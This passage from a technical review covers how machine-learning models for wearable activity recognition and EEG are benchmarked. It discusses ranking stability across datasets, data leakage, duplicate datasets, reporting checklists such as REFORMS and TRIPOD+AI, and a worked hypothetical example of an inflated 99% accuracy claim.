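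| TinyHAR | 2022 | 253,000 | 73.6% |
| TinierHAR | 2025 | 22,000 | 73.0% |
| LITEWAY-Light | 2026 | 5,400 | 72.5% |
| Random forest | – | – | 70.0% |
| DeepConvLSTM | 2016 | 1,080,000 | 68.3% |
| k-nearest neighbours | – | – | 49.6% |

CNN-HAR, the oldest network, ranks first, and eight networks are within 2.5 points of each other. Newer networks are not more accurate on average, though some need much less computation. On a microcontroller, CNN-HAR takes about 26 times as long as LITEWAY-Light to process a window.

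CNN-HAR leads overall because it rarely scores far below the best method. It has the highest score on only five of the 29 datasets, and Triple-Cross-Attn beats it on 15. Random forest has the highest score on six datasets and beats CNN-HAR on 11, but it trails the best method by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 3.1 for CNN-HAR.

The order within the leading group is uncertain because Burzer and colleagues trained each network with one seed per fold and report no significance tests or confidence intervals over datasets. The uniform settings may also favour some networks. In the CTNet example, changing one setting added 2.7 points, more than the spread of the leading eight. The benchmark therefore compares networks as their designers released them, not as they might perform after tuning. The team didn't tune random forest either, so it might also improve.

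The 29 datasets are also not fully independent. WISDM-19 counts as two datasets, one of phone recordings and one of watch recordings from the same 51 people. HAPT is a later release of the UCI-HAR recordings.

### How many datasets a ranking needs

Burzer and colleagues tested whether a ranking from one set of datasets holds on another. They measured agreement with *Kendall's tau*, which looks at every pair of models and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order. For $M$ models,

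$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{M(M-1)/2}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. Suppose one dataset ranks three models A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B. Two of the three pairs keep their order and one swaps, so tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that swap is $(1-\tau)/2$.

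The team drew two non-overlapping sets of datasets at random and ranked the methods by their mean macro-F1 on each set. They repeated this 2,000 times for each set size. They left out k-nearest neighbours and support vector machines because these two methods always came last, which would have made the rankings look more stable. The last column follows from the formula above.

| Datasets in each set | Median tau | Pairs that swap |
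|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.35 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.47 | 27% |
| 5 | 0.52 | 24% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 19% |
| 14 | 0.68 | 16% |

If a paper shows on one dataset that network A beats network B, the chance that B wins on another dataset is about 40%, not much below the 50% expected by chance. In 5% of the single-dataset draws, tau was below −0.16, so the rankings tended to contradict each other. The original papers of six of the 16 networks used none of the 29 datasets except Opportunity and PAMAP2. Even with two datasets, about a third of the pairs still change order.

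Burzer and colleagues suggest about ten datasets as a reasonable minimum. Many of the remaining swaps in rank are between networks with nearly equal scores, and tau counts a swap fully even if the scores differ by a tenth of a point. When the team compared mean scores instead of ranks, the correlation between two sets of 14 datasets was 0.87. A ranking from all 29 datasets is probably more stable than one from 14, but checking that directly would take another 29.

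Some of the differences in network rankings between datasets are noise. With one random seed and a few test subjects, two networks could swap ranks if the experiment were repeated on similar data. On 23 of the 29 datasets, scores varied more between test folds than between networks.

Some of the variation in model rankings comes from real differences between datasets, especially in the number of channels. Random forest has an average rank of 13.1 on datasets with fewer than nine channels and 6.1 on the others. DeepConvLSTM, which processes a window step by step with a memory of earlier steps, shows the opposite pattern, with average ranks of 10.6 and 13.5. Rankings also agree better between datasets with similar numbers of channels. Someone building a recogniser for a single wrist sensor should therefore give more weight to results from datasets with few channels than to the overall ranking.

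### The drop on new people

HARENA also shows how much accuracy a network loses on people it was not trained on. Burzer and colleagues compared each method's macro-F1 on validation windows from the training people with its macro-F1 on the test people. With three-second windows, the median drop across the datasets was 15.0 points. The choice of network mattered much less, as the middle half of the methods were within 4.8 points of each other on a typical dataset.

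| Dataset | People | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| WISDM-19, phone | 51 | 50.5 points |
| RealLifeHAR | 17 | 46.2 points |
| AICOS-HAR | 94 | 37.8 points |
| UCI-HAR | 30 | 3.9 points |

The volunteers for UCI-HAR performed scripted activities in a laboratory with the phone in a fixed place. The RealLifeHAR team recorded people in their daily lives, and AICOS-HAR covers several devices and positions on the body.

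The size of the drop was almost unrelated to the number of people in the dataset (rank correlation −0.07, where 0 means no relationship), even though a network trained on more people has seen more ways of moving. Burzer and colleagues conclude that varied recording conditions matter more than the number of people.

Adding more people to a single dataset can still help a lot, as in Saeb and colleagues' experiment on UCI-HAR. The correlation doesn't rule this out, because it compares datasets that also differ in their activities, devices and settings, and two of the largest datasets happen to be among the most varied.

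The change of person accounts for only part of the 15-point gap. The validation windows shared no measurements with the training windows, but they came from the same sessions, so the phone was in the same pocket and the person was often on the same walk. The model would probably score lower on data from a known user on a later day. The validation score is also slightly too high because it was used to decide when to stop training.

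### Overfitting to familiar datasets

When researchers test new designs on the same few datasets for years, they may keep the ideas that suit those datasets and drop others that would have worked better elsewhere. This *benchmark overfitting* can happen without leakage in any individual paper, because each researcher has read the earlier results.

Burzer and colleagues looked for it in two ways. For each network, they separated the datasets in its original paper from all the others. The familiar datasets were easier on average, so they compared the network with the median method on the same dataset:

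$$R_{m,d} = F_{m,d} - \operatorname{median}_{m'} F_{m',d}$$

Here $F_{m,d}$ is the macro-F1 of network $m$ on dataset $d$. An overfitted network should have a higher average $R$ on the datasets from its own paper. With three-second windows, eight of the 16 networks did better on those datasets than on the others, and eight did worse.

They also ranked all the methods twice, once on the 15 datasets that appeared in at least one of the original papers and once on the 14 that appeared in none. Tau between the two rankings was 0.80, about the same as for random divisions of the datasets (0.77). The eight leading networks took the top eight places in both rankings.

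The test would probably have detected a large advantage for individual networks, but it could miss other kinds of overfitting:

- **Unreported datasets.** A designer may have tried a network on a dataset and left it out of the paper. Burzer and colleagues would then count that dataset as unfamiliar.
- **Overfitting by the whole field.** If every network suited Opportunity equally well because everyone had tested on it, the median would rise as well and $R$ would not change.
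- **Overfitted training settings.** The benchmark replaced the original learning rates and stopping rules, so it could not detect whether those had been tuned too closely to the familiar datasets.
- **Small effects.** For six of the networks, the benchmark had no familiar datasets other than Opportunity and PAMAP2, which makes their averages unreliable.

A public leaderboard can cause the same problem, because future designers can tune their networks to its 29 datasets. Burzer and colleagues plan to keep adding datasets, and each new one would test any network designed before it was added.

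### MOABB and personal brain–computer interfaces

EEG researchers have had a shared benchmark, MOABB ("Mother of All BCI Benchmarks"), since 2018. This open-source software loads public datasets, filters the signals, cuts out the trials, and splits and scores them in a standard way. It can test a model within one session, on a person's other sessions, or on other people.

In *The largest EEG-based BCI reproducibility study for open science*, Chevallier, Carrara and colleagues (2024) used MOABB to rerun 30 methods on 36 datasets. Fourteen datasets covered imagined movement, 15 covered the P300 response, and seven covered *steady-state visually evoked potentials* (SSVEP), the brain's rhythmic response to a flickering light.

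*Riemannian* methods did best on every dataset when the team averaged the methods in each category. These classical methods summarise each trial by a covariance matrix, which records how strongly the signals at each pair of electrodes vary together. They then compare trials by the distance between their matrices $P_1$ and $P_2$:

$$\delta(P_1,P_2) = \sqrt{\sum_i \log^2 \lambda_i\!\left(P_1^{-1}P_2\right)}$$

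where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $P_1^{-1}P_2$. If the amplifier doubled every voltage, both matrices would become four times as large, but $P_1^{-1}P_2$ and the distance would stay the same. The distance also stays the same under any other invertible linear mixing of the electrodes, which makes the methods robust to many differences in how a signal reaches the scalp.

The six deep networks in the study usually did worse. They generally needed more than 150 trials of each class, and IV-2a has only 72 per session. Five-fold cross-validation leaves about 58 of those for training. Three older networks, ShallowConvNet, EEGNet and DeepConvNet, did better with few trials and beat three newer ones. Chevallier and colleagues attribute this to the older networks' better-tested settings.

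The comparison favoured the classical methods because the team tuned most of them with nested cross-validation but left the networks at their published settings and used no data augmentation. The study is good evidence of how existing methods perform off the shelf, which is what the team wanted to know.

The comparison by Chevallier and colleagues is weaker evidence about brain-computer interfaces in actual use, and it does not cover new users. The team trained and tested each model on one person's trials from a single session, and shuffled those trials before splitting them into training and test sets. A model could therefore learn from trials recorded after the ones it had to label. The team describes the scores as an upper bound on what a live system would achieve.

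### Combining tests from several datasets

For each dataset, MOABB compares two methods with a paired test over people, such as the sign-flip test. It then combines the p-values with *Stouffer's method*. Each one-sided p-value $p_i$ becomes a z-score, and larger datasets get more weight:

$$Z = \sum_i w_i\,\Phi^{-1}(1-p_i), \qquad w_i = \sqrt{\frac{N_i}{\sum_j N_j}}$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of people in dataset $i$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a z-score.

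Suppose a new method beats an old one on three datasets of 9, 16 and 25 people, with a one-sided p-value of 0.10 each time. Each z-score is 1.28, and the weights are 0.42, 0.57 and 0.71. The combined z-score is 2.17, which gives a p-value of 0.015. Together, the three inconclusive results are fairly good evidence that the new method is better.

One large dataset with a strong effect can produce a low combined p-value even if the method is not better on every dataset. Researchers should therefore also publish the difference in performance on each dataset. The variation in those differences is the best guide to what will happen on a new dataset. This way of combining p-values also requires the datasets to be independent, so the same people must not appear in more than one.

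### Benchmarks of EEG foundation models

Several teams published benchmarks of EEG foundation models in 2025 and 2026. They all wanted to replace the mix of datasets and procedures in the original papers, but they compared different models. The counts for *AdaBrain-Bench* (2025) and *EEG-FM-Bench* (2025) come from *NeuroAtlas* (Kontras, Osselaer and colleagues, 2026). The other two benchmarks in the table are *NeuralBench* (Banville, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2026) and *EEG-FM-Audit* (Wang, Yang and Coyle, 2026).

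| Benchmark | Datasets | EEG foundation models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBrain-Bench | 13 | 4 | Networks trained from scratch |
| EEG-FM-Bench | 14 | 7 | 2 general time-series models |
| NeuralBench | 94 | 6 | 8 networks trained from scratch; classical methods |
| NeuroAtlas | 42 | 10 | 3 general time-series models; 7 models trained on labelled EEG |
| EEG-FM-Audit | 4 | 4 | 5 networks trained with labels |

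Banville and colleagues compared models on 36 tasks, from sleep staging to identifying which picture a person is looking at. They fine-tuned every foundation model and trained the other networks from scratch. Three foundation models, REVE, LaBraM and LUNA, had the best average ranks in the basic version of the benchmark, which has one dataset per task, but their lead was small. CTNet, with about 150,000 adjustable weights, came close to REVE, which has 69 million. In the full version, with up to 24 datasets per task, CTNet overtook LUNA to rank third.

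The basic and full rankings share much of their data because most tasks have only one dataset. Tau between them was 0.926, so they seem far more stable than anything in HARENA, but Burzer and colleagues compared sets with no datasets in common.

The EEG rankings can also change a lot between datasets for the same task. For SSVEP, foundation models were mostly ahead on two datasets, and networks trained from scratch were mostly ahead on a third. On three others, a classical method beat all or most of the other methods.

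Kontras and colleagues kept the pretrained weights fixed and trained only a simple classifier on each model's output. For seizure detection, they measured the share of seizures a model found at false-alarm rates from 0.1 to 100 per hour, and summarised it as a score between 0 and 1. An untrained network scored 0.44 on average over seven datasets, and most of the pretrained models were within about 0.05 of that. The best two, NeuroLM and REVE, scored 0.55, but the top model differed between datasets.

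General time-series models, which had never been trained on EEG, did about as well as many of the EEG models. This suggests that some of the benefit of pretraining has little to do with EEG.

### Why the EEG benchmarks disagree

*NeuralBench* suggests that foundation models are slightly ahead, while *NeuroAtlas* suggests that most are barely better than an untrained network. Both can be right, because the two teams used the models differently. With fixed weights, the score depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning can change all the weights, so a model whose original output is of little use may still be a good starting point. In *Matched-Input Estimates Differ in Sign Across Architectures*, CBraMod's accuracy on IV-2a was 39.3% with fixed weights and 48.0% after fine-tuning.

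The amount of tuning also matters. Banville and colleagues used nearly the same training settings for every network, with a learning rate of 0.0001 and at most 50 epochs. For small networks, Chevallier and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high and a maximum of six times as many epochs, so Banville and colleagues' settings may have left some of the small networks undertrained. Wang, Yang and Coyle tuned each model separately and found that networks trained only on the labelled data sometimes matched or beat the foundation models, with far fewer weights.

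The choice of score can also change the ranking. Kontras and colleagues scored seizure detectors by AUC over windows and by the share of seizures found at a given false-alarm rate. The two scores gave different rankings on all seven datasets. A model can have a high AUC and still raise too many false alarms for a hospital, because nearly all windows are normal.

In *NeuroAtlas*, models trained on labelled EEG did better at sleep staging than foundation models, mainly because they received a sequence of 30-second segments as input. When Kontras and colleagues gave them one segment at a time, as they had with the foundation models, most of the lead disappeared.

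Some foundation models had trained on recordings from the test datasets, without the labels. Banville and colleagues marked these cases but kept them because they saw no clear sign that the overlap raised scores. This is a weak check, since the models differ in many other ways. They also split each dataset into training, validation and test data only once and used three random seeds, so their error bars show the variation between training runs but leave out the variation between people.

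*NeuralBench* and MOABB can give very different impressions of how well models decode motor imagery because they test them differently. In *NeuralBench*, Banville and colleagues tested models on people who were not in the training data, and many scores were close to those of a model that always gives the most common answer. In the MOABB study, Chevallier and colleagues trained and tested models on the same person in the same session, which is much easier.

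### Testing on a dataset the model has never seen

In the benchmarks so far, the researchers usually trained part of the model on labelled data from the test dataset. A harder test is to train on several datasets and hold out another one completely. This shows whether a model works with a different device, laboratory and group of people, as it would have to in a product.

When Kontras and colleagues trained the simple classifier for seizure detection only on labels from datasets other than the test dataset, every foundation model lost between a quarter and nearly half of its score. All of them then did worse than an untrained network whose classifier had used labels from the test dataset, so for this task those labels helped more than pretraining did.

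Pretraining on one dataset and testing on others is a less strict test if the researcher still uses labels from the others. In *Bio-Inspired Self-Supervised Learning for Wrist-worn Accelerometer Data*, Tarale, Chu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on about 28,000 hours of wrist movement from 11,000 people in NHANES, a US health survey. They then trained a simple classifier on each of six activity datasets and tested it on people who were not in its training data. Their model's macro-F1 was on average 6% higher than that of the other methods they pretrained on the same recordings. Using the same recordings makes the comparison fair, but the result does not show how well the model would do on a seventh dataset without labels.

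Pooling datasets for training exposes a model to more people and more varied conditions. According to *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding*, pooling can also make the model worse if the sources are too different, an effect called *negative transfer*. Some methods reduce this effect by giving more weight to data from the people who most resemble the new user, which requires some of that user's data.

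Differences in sensors are the most obvious obstacle to pooling datasets. Activity datasets are recorded with anything from one accelerometer to a whole suit of sensors. The public EEG datasets in the same survey were recorded with between 2 and 128 electrodes, at between 100 and 1,000 readings a second. Researchers can resample the signals and keep only the channels that all the datasets share, but this may throw away most of the data. Alternatively, they can add a layer that converts one set of electrodes into another. Banville and colleagues suspect that such a layer partly explains the poor results of two foundation models, BENDR and BIOT.

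Labels can differ even when the task has the same name. "Motor imagery" can mean left hand against right hand or right hand against feet, and Chevallier and colleagues found the second clearly easier, including in datasets that contain both. A model may therefore seem to improve when it moves from the first to the second. Researchers should first keep only the classes that mean the same thing in every dataset.

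Pooling datasets also gives a network a new shortcut. Suppose one dataset supplies most of the Alzheimer's patients and another most of the healthy people. A network can then classify people by recognising which amplifier recorded their data. Splitting by person does not prevent this, because the test subjects from the first dataset are mostly patients too. Each dataset in the pool needs both groups, and holding out a whole dataset for testing will usually expose the problem.

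### The same recordings under two names

Holding out a dataset achieves nothing if the same recordings are in the training data under another name. Such duplicates are easy to miss with EEG because MOABB names datasets after their source or first author.

| Common name | Name in MOABB | People |
|---|---|---|
| BCI Competition IV-2a | BNCI2014_001 | 9 |
| BCI Competition IV-2b | BNCI2014_004 | 9 |
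| OpenBMI | Lee2019 | 54 |
| GigaScience MI | Cho2017 | 52 |

BNCI2014_001 and IV-2a are two names for the same dataset, so a researcher who trains on one and tests on the other is testing on the same people. Listing them as separate datasets also makes a result look replicated when it has not been. *Matched-Input Estimates Differ in Sign Across Architectures* avoids this by using BNCI2014-004 as its second dataset.

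Different datasets can include the same people. The three Lee2019 datasets in MOABB, which cover imagined movement, P300 and SSVEP, were recorded from the same 54 volunteers. If a model is trained on one and tested on another, no person's data should be in both the training and test sets.

Before pooling datasets, researchers should check for shared recordings by comparing the number of people, the electrodes, the sampling rate and the number of trials, and read the original papers if these match. Comparing the signals is more reliable than comparing files, since two copies of a recording may differ in format, filtering or sampling rate.

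## Reporting a study and checking a published one

Readers can find leakage, a lucky split or an unfair comparison only if the authors describe the experiment in enough detail. Most of the details needed are short, and the authors already have them when they finish the experiment.

### What to release

| What authors should release | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Subject numbers in the training, validation and test data of every fold | Identity leakage |
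| Window length, overlap and the start time of each window | Overlap leakage |
| Every preprocessing step in order, including where the split comes | Normalising, selecting features or oversampling with test people included |
| The rule for stopping and for choosing the final network | Selection leakage |
| Every setting tried, including those the authors abandoned | Presenting the best of many attempts as a single attempt |
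| All seeds, with the score for each | Reporting only the luckiest run |
| Versions of the dataset, code and software | Reruns that fail or use different data |
| A score for each person and a prediction for each window | Error bars that treat windows as independent |
| Code that rebuilds the tables | Copying mistakes and missing runs |

The predictions are probably the most useful item to share. Authors can save one row per test window, with the person's number in the original dataset, the start time, the fold, the seed, the true label and the predicted label. For PAMAP2 with 19,266 windows and five seeds, that is 96,330 rows, or about 5 megabytes. Another researcher can use the file to calculate a different score, calculate a confidence interval for it by resampling people, or run a paired test against a new model, all without training a network.

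*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) recommends providing a script that reproduces every result but acknowledges that this standard is hard to meet. Nobody is likely to repeat the more than 100,000 training runs in Del Pup and colleagues' study to check one table. Authors can make checking require much less computation by writing two scripts, one that trains the networks and another that rebuilds the tables from the saved predictions.

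"We filtered the signals" is too vague for anyone to repeat the filtering. Razmara and colleagues recommend stating the filter type and cutoff frequencies. Del Pup and colleagues give a good example of full reporting. They list 15 preprocessing steps in order, mark which task used each step, name the version of their preprocessing software, and give the subject numbers of the three people they excluded.

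### Eight types of leakage

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) divides leakage into eight types. The examples below apply these types to medical and sensor data.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test data | Scoring a network on its training windows |
| Preprocessing on all the data | Oversampling a rare class before the split |
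| Feature selection on all the data | Choosing electrodes with the test people included |
| Duplicates | Training and testing on one recording under two names |
| Features the model should not have | Predicting high blood pressure from the use of blood-pressure drugs |
| Training on the future | Training on minutes recorded after the test minutes |
| Dependent samples | Putting one person's windows on both sides |
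| Unrepresentative test data | Leaving borderline cases out of an autism study |

Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage broadly. Many researchers would call the last of their eight types a sampling problem, but they include it because it also makes a model look better than it is. Dependent samples count as leakage only if the claim is about data without the same dependence, so a personal model can be trained on its user's earlier recordings. Stopping training at the epoch that gives the best result on the test person fails to separate training from testing, although none of the eight types describes it exactly.

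Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 papers that reported leakage in their own fields, together covering 294 affected papers across 17 fields. By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 such papers, covering 648 affected papers across 30 fields.

The increase doesn't show that leakage is becoming more common, because the count depends on who has looked for it. One review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 648. The total is also a lower bound, since most of the reviewers read only the papers, not the code.

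### What the checklists ask for

Kapoor and Narayanan turned their eight types of leakage into a *model info sheet*, a form with 21 questions. Authors have to argue that they kept the training and test data apart, that every feature is legitimate, and that the test data represent the population they make claims about.

Nineteen researchers from several fields agreed on the 32 items in REFORMS, which include leakage, the choice of baselines, the tuning, the uncertainty of the scores and the computing environment. For one item, authors report how they dealt with dependent samples, for example by keeping all samples from a patient on one side of the split. REFORMS is for studies that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. It isn't intended for papers that only introduce a new network, though many of its items suit them too.

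*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items to report in studies of medical prediction models. These include the number of people used for development, tuning and evaluation, so readers could see if a test set had only four people. The glossary says that no participant should be in both the training and the evaluation data.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging a study's quality and risk of bias. It has 16 questions about developing the model and 18 about evaluating it, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that used it. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* explains that the questions on analysis cover data leakage and the validation strategy. In *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction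 Using Mobile Sensing Data*, reviewers rated a model's overall evaluation as high risk if any of the tool's four areas was high risk.

Del Pup and colleagues follow a checklist made for deep learning on EEG. It covers the dataset, preprocessing, network design, data partitioning, training settings and evaluation.

| Checklist | Best use | Main limitation for small sensor datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Model info sheet | Checking one's own study for leakage | Covers only leakage |
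| REFORMS | Reporting a scientific claim | No item specifically on window overlap |
| TRIPOD+AI | Reporting a medical model | No item specifically on window overlap |
| PROBAST+AI | Judging someone else's medical model | Depends on what the authors reported |
| EEG deep-learning checklist | Describing an EEG experiment | Good reporting does not make the method sound |

Del Pup and colleagues' own paper meets the checklist, even though the scores from its three methods without nesting are too high. Collins and colleagues warn that TRIPOD+AI is likewise not a tool for judging quality.

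The model info sheet plus the nine items above is a sensible choice for an activity or EEG paper. A paper that claims to diagnose patients should also follow TRIPOD+AI.

### Whether checklists help, and whether code runs

There is some evidence that checklists lead authors to share more code and data. About half the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2018 came with both. In 2019 the conference introduced a checklist that recommended sharing them, and the proportion rose to over 75%. Attitudes to sharing code may have been changing anyway, so the checklist may not account for all of the increase.

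There is much less evidence that checklists prevent leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan tried their info sheet on four papers about predicting civil wars and concluded that it would have revealed the leakage in all of them, but they already knew what the errors were. A stronger test would give the sheet to authors who don't know whether their study leaks, and count how many find the problem.

Compliance is also hard to measure. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) introduced a scoring system so that researchers can compare the completeness of model reporting across fields. Kapoor and colleagues cite an older analysis of 400 papers from leading conferences, which found that no paper met all its criteria for reproducibility and that papers typically met 20% to 30% of them.

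Kapoor and colleagues also collected figures on whether outsiders could get the materials and use them:

| What researchers tried | Result |
|---|---|
| Asking the authors of 204 papers in *Science* for data and code | 44% replied |
| Getting data from 1,792 biomedical papers that promised it on request | 7% shared it |
| Verifying 12 papers for a special issue of a journal | 7 verified after 13 months |

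These figures come from different fields and are several years old, but recent EEG code can also be hard to use. In *Coordinate-conditioned detector-atom network for montage-agnostic EEG channel completion*, Higashi (2026) wanted to compare a new method with four recent models. One model's code lacked a module and would not run. Another team had not released the part of the network needed for the comparison. The third model's code ran only after Higashi changed about 40 lines in six files, and one of its main components still didn't work. The fourth ran, but its reconstructions were no better than predicting zero.

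A failed rerun doesn't prove that a published model is bad. Higashi notes that the patched model may be better than its score suggests. If its designers had released their predictions, other researchers could at least have checked the original score without repairing the code.

### Six checks for a published paper

Readers can do these checks in a few minutes:

1. **Count the people.** Count those in the test data as well as those in the dataset, and check that they are all real.
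2. **Find the sentence that defines the split.** "We held out all recordings from each subject" is clear. "We used an 80/20 split" is not.
3. **Compare the number of folds with the number of people.** If there are more folds than people, at least one person's data must be in two folds, so that person is in both the training and the test data.
4. **Look for a separate validation set.** If the paper mentions early stopping or a "best model" but only training and test data, the test data probably made the choice.
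5. **Look at the score for each person.** One average can hide a model that fails for several people.
6. **Ask whether the authors reran the baselines.** Copied scores may come from a different split, window length or number of people.

*Learning Under Extreme Data Scarcity* (Rahman, 2026) shows why reporting the number of people in the dataset is not enough. The study used brain scans from 40 people to detect early Parkinson's disease, but each subject-wise test set had only four people. Rahman also drew the subject-wise split several times and selected the one with the highest test score, to show how much a lucky draw can raise the score. Rahman discloses this selection in the paper; otherwise, a reader would have taken the split for an ordinary subject-wise one.

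### An invented paper with 99% accuracy

Suppose a paper introduces a network that recognises eight activities from a wrist sensor. Ten people wore the sensor for 15 to 26 minutes each, 200 minutes in total. The authors cut the recordings into 12,000 two-second windows and used "ten-fold cross-validation", with 1,200 windows in each fold. They trained the network for 200 epochs and "report the best accuracy", which is 99.1% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points across folds. The best older network in their table scores 96.4%, with a citation to its original paper.

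**People.** Ten people are few, so even a perfect experiment would leave a lot of uncertainty about new users.

The paper does not specify whether its folds divide the data by person or by window. With ten folds and ten people, the split could be leave-one-subject-out, and a hurried reader might assume it is.

The folds cannot each hold one person, because they all have exactly 1,200 windows. If a new window starts every second, a person recorded for 15 minutes contributes about 900 windows and one recorded for 26 minutes about 1,560, so one-person folds would differ in size. Windows from the same person must therefore be in different folds.

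The small spread between folds points the same way. If each of 1,200 independent windows has a 99.1% chance of being right, the standard deviation of a fold's accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.991 \times 0.009}{1200}} = 0.0027$$

or 0.27 points. The reported 0.3 is almost exactly what random folds would give, whereas different people usually produce a much larger spread.

The windows also overlap, though the paper doesn't mention it. Without overlap, 12,000 two-second windows would need 400 minutes of recording, but only 200 were recorded. When half-overlapping windows are split randomly into ten folds, about 99% of the test windows share measurements with a training window.

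**Validation.** The paper mentions no validation data and reports the best result from 200 epochs, so the epoch was almost certainly chosen using the test fold.

**Scores for each person.** The paper has none, so a reader can't calculate an interval for new people.

**Baselines.** The 96.4% comes from another paper. If that team held out whole people, the older network may well be the better one.

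The 99.1% shows that the network can label a moment when it has trained on neighbouring moments from the same person, but not how well it would do on an eleventh person. Readers can't estimate that by subtracting a typical amount, because the drop in performance between testing on random windows and testing on whole people held out of training differed widely between the datasets that Jordao and colleagues tested. The new network might still be good, but readers can't tell from the paper.

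### When the paper doesn't say

If the same paper left out the fold sizes and the recording times, the small spread would still be suspicious. But ten people who were all easy to classify could also produce it, so the right verdict on the split would be "unclear".

| Missing information | What a reader can conclude | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in each fold | The score is not reliable evidence about new people | Fold sizes, code, saved predictions |
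| How the authors chose the final network | The score may be too high by an unknown amount | The data that the code monitors during training |
| Whether windows overlap | A random split may share measurements; a subject-wise split can't | Number of windows compared with recording time |
| Scores for each person | The uncertainty for new people is unknown | Supplementary files |
| Source of the baseline scores | The lead may come from the procedure | The older papers' tables |

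In Python code, the split is often easy to find. With the scikit-learn library, `KFold` or `train_test_split` applied to a list of windows usually means a record-wise split. `GroupKFold` or `LeaveOneGroupOut` with subject numbers as the groups means a subject-wise split.

A review should count missing information separately from proven bias, and PROBAST+AI has a "no information" answer for this reason. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* omits a full PROBAST+AI assessment because many older studies did not report details such as safeguards against leakage. The reviewers expected the ratings to reflect poor reporting more than demonstrated bias.

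A paper can also pass all six checks and still be wrong. According to Princeton University, nobody could have found the errors in the four civil war papers just by reading the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan found the errors because the authors had shared their code and data.

### A ten-point gain that disappeared

*Channel completion* estimates the signals that missing EEG electrodes would have recorded from those of the electrodes that are present. K M, Parashiva and Vinod reported in the *Journal of Neural Engineering* in 2026 that combining completed signals with real ones raised the accuracy of a movement classifier by ten points. They used dataset 1 from BCI Competition IV, which has seven subjects.

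Higashi wrote a new version of their completion network and tested the claim with EEGNet, holding out one subject at a time. Accuracy was 53.9% with real signals alone, 54.1% with the combined signals, and 56.1% with Higashi's own completion method. These differences were small compared with the variation between subjects.

The competition's organisers had artificially generated the signals for three of the seven subjects. When Higashi estimated missing channels by spherical spline interpolation, a classical method, the errors were 51 to 489 µV² for these three, compared with 2 to 6 µV² for the four real people. The average error over all seven therefore mostly reflects the artificial data.

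The original comparison also seems to have used a badly configured baseline. Over all seven subjects, Higashi's spline interpolation had errors of 118 to 131 µV², while the original paper reported 305 to 1,156 µV² for the same method. Higashi's version of the completion network had errors of 303 to 348 µV², within the original paper's range of 260 to 431 µV². Properly configured spline interpolation therefore had less than half the error of the network, which had looked competitive in the original paper.

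The rerun is good evidence that the ten-point gain doesn't automatically carry over to new subjects, but it doesn't show that the original team miscalculated the gain. They used five-fold cross-validation, while Higashi held out whole subjects. Higashi also rewrote the method, used a single seed, and kept the artificial subjects in this test. With two classes, 53.9% is barely above guessing, so a useful improvement in the signals might not have shown up.

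The labels are also a problem. The original paper describes the task as imagining left-hand or right-hand movement, but two of the real subjects imagined moving the left hand or a foot. A classifier trained on one pair of movements may do badly on the other, however good the signals are.

A better test would be to run the original code with both kinds of split on the four real people, keeping the two tasks separate. Even then, four people are too few for a Wilcoxon test to give a significant result.

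### What reviewers can ask for

A reviewer rarely has time to rerun an experiment, but can check for many of the likely errors by asking which people were in the test data of the first fold and which data were used to decide when to stop training. If each person has a single diagnosis and the network is small enough to retrain, the reviewer can also ask for the label-shuffling test.

Model info sheets make such questions routine, but authors can fill them in wrongly, and a reviewer without experience in machine learning may not notice. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data. Without them, a completed form may give false reassurance.

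### What journals can require

Journals can ask authors to say whether code is available, require them to deposit it in a trusted repository, or run it before publication. Kapoor and colleagues describe these as the three levels of the Transparency and Openness Promotion standards.

Requiring a deposit at publication is much safer than accepting a promise to share later, as the 7% figure shows. Running the code gives stronger evidence but takes a lot of work and does not catch leakage.

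Journals could ask authors to submit the subject numbers for every fold. A short program could then confirm within seconds that no subject is in both the training and test sets of the same fold. This wouldn't catch selection leakage or a person listed under two numbers, but it would catch one of the most damaging mistakes with almost no effort.

### Official folds and hidden test labels

Dataset maintainers can publish official folds in a file that lists which subjects belong in the training, validation and test data in each round. Papers that use these folds are easier to compare, and their authors have less freedom to pick a favourable split. Seven of the 22 papers in Kapoor and Narayanan's survey described problems that arose even with standard datasets, often because there was no agreed split or score.

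The cross-validation folds should hold out each person once, and dataset maintainers need separate folds for new users and known users. The main drawback of shared folds is that researchers may overfit to the benchmark. Authors can check for this by repeating their final comparison on another dataset.

A maintainer can go further and keep the test labels secret. Researchers then submit predictions, and an independent organiser scores them. This prevents authors from tuning directly on the test labels, but it has several costs:

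- **Repeated entries leak information.** With many entries, the winner's score will probably be too high, as it is when a researcher reports the best of many settings.
- **The signals are still visible.** Entrants can adapt their models to the test recordings or label some of them by hand. Asking for programs instead of predictions prevents this, but someone has to run them.
- **Fewer people remain for training.** This matters a great deal when a dataset has only nine.
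- **One score can dominate research.** Kapoor and Narayanan warn that communities with leaderboards may neglect everything the chosen score leaves out.

Hiding labels also doesn't help with datasets such as BCI Competition IV-2a, whose test labels have been public for years. Their maintainers would have to record new subjects. A small secret test set from these subjects, with a strict limit on submissions, would be more useful than a permanent leaderboard on the old data.

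Maintainers can fix other problems without collecting new data. They can release continuous recordings instead of ready-made windows, give each person the same ID number in every session, and clearly label artificial subjects in the data files. Corrections make new scores harder to compare with old ones, so each release needs a version number that authors can cite.
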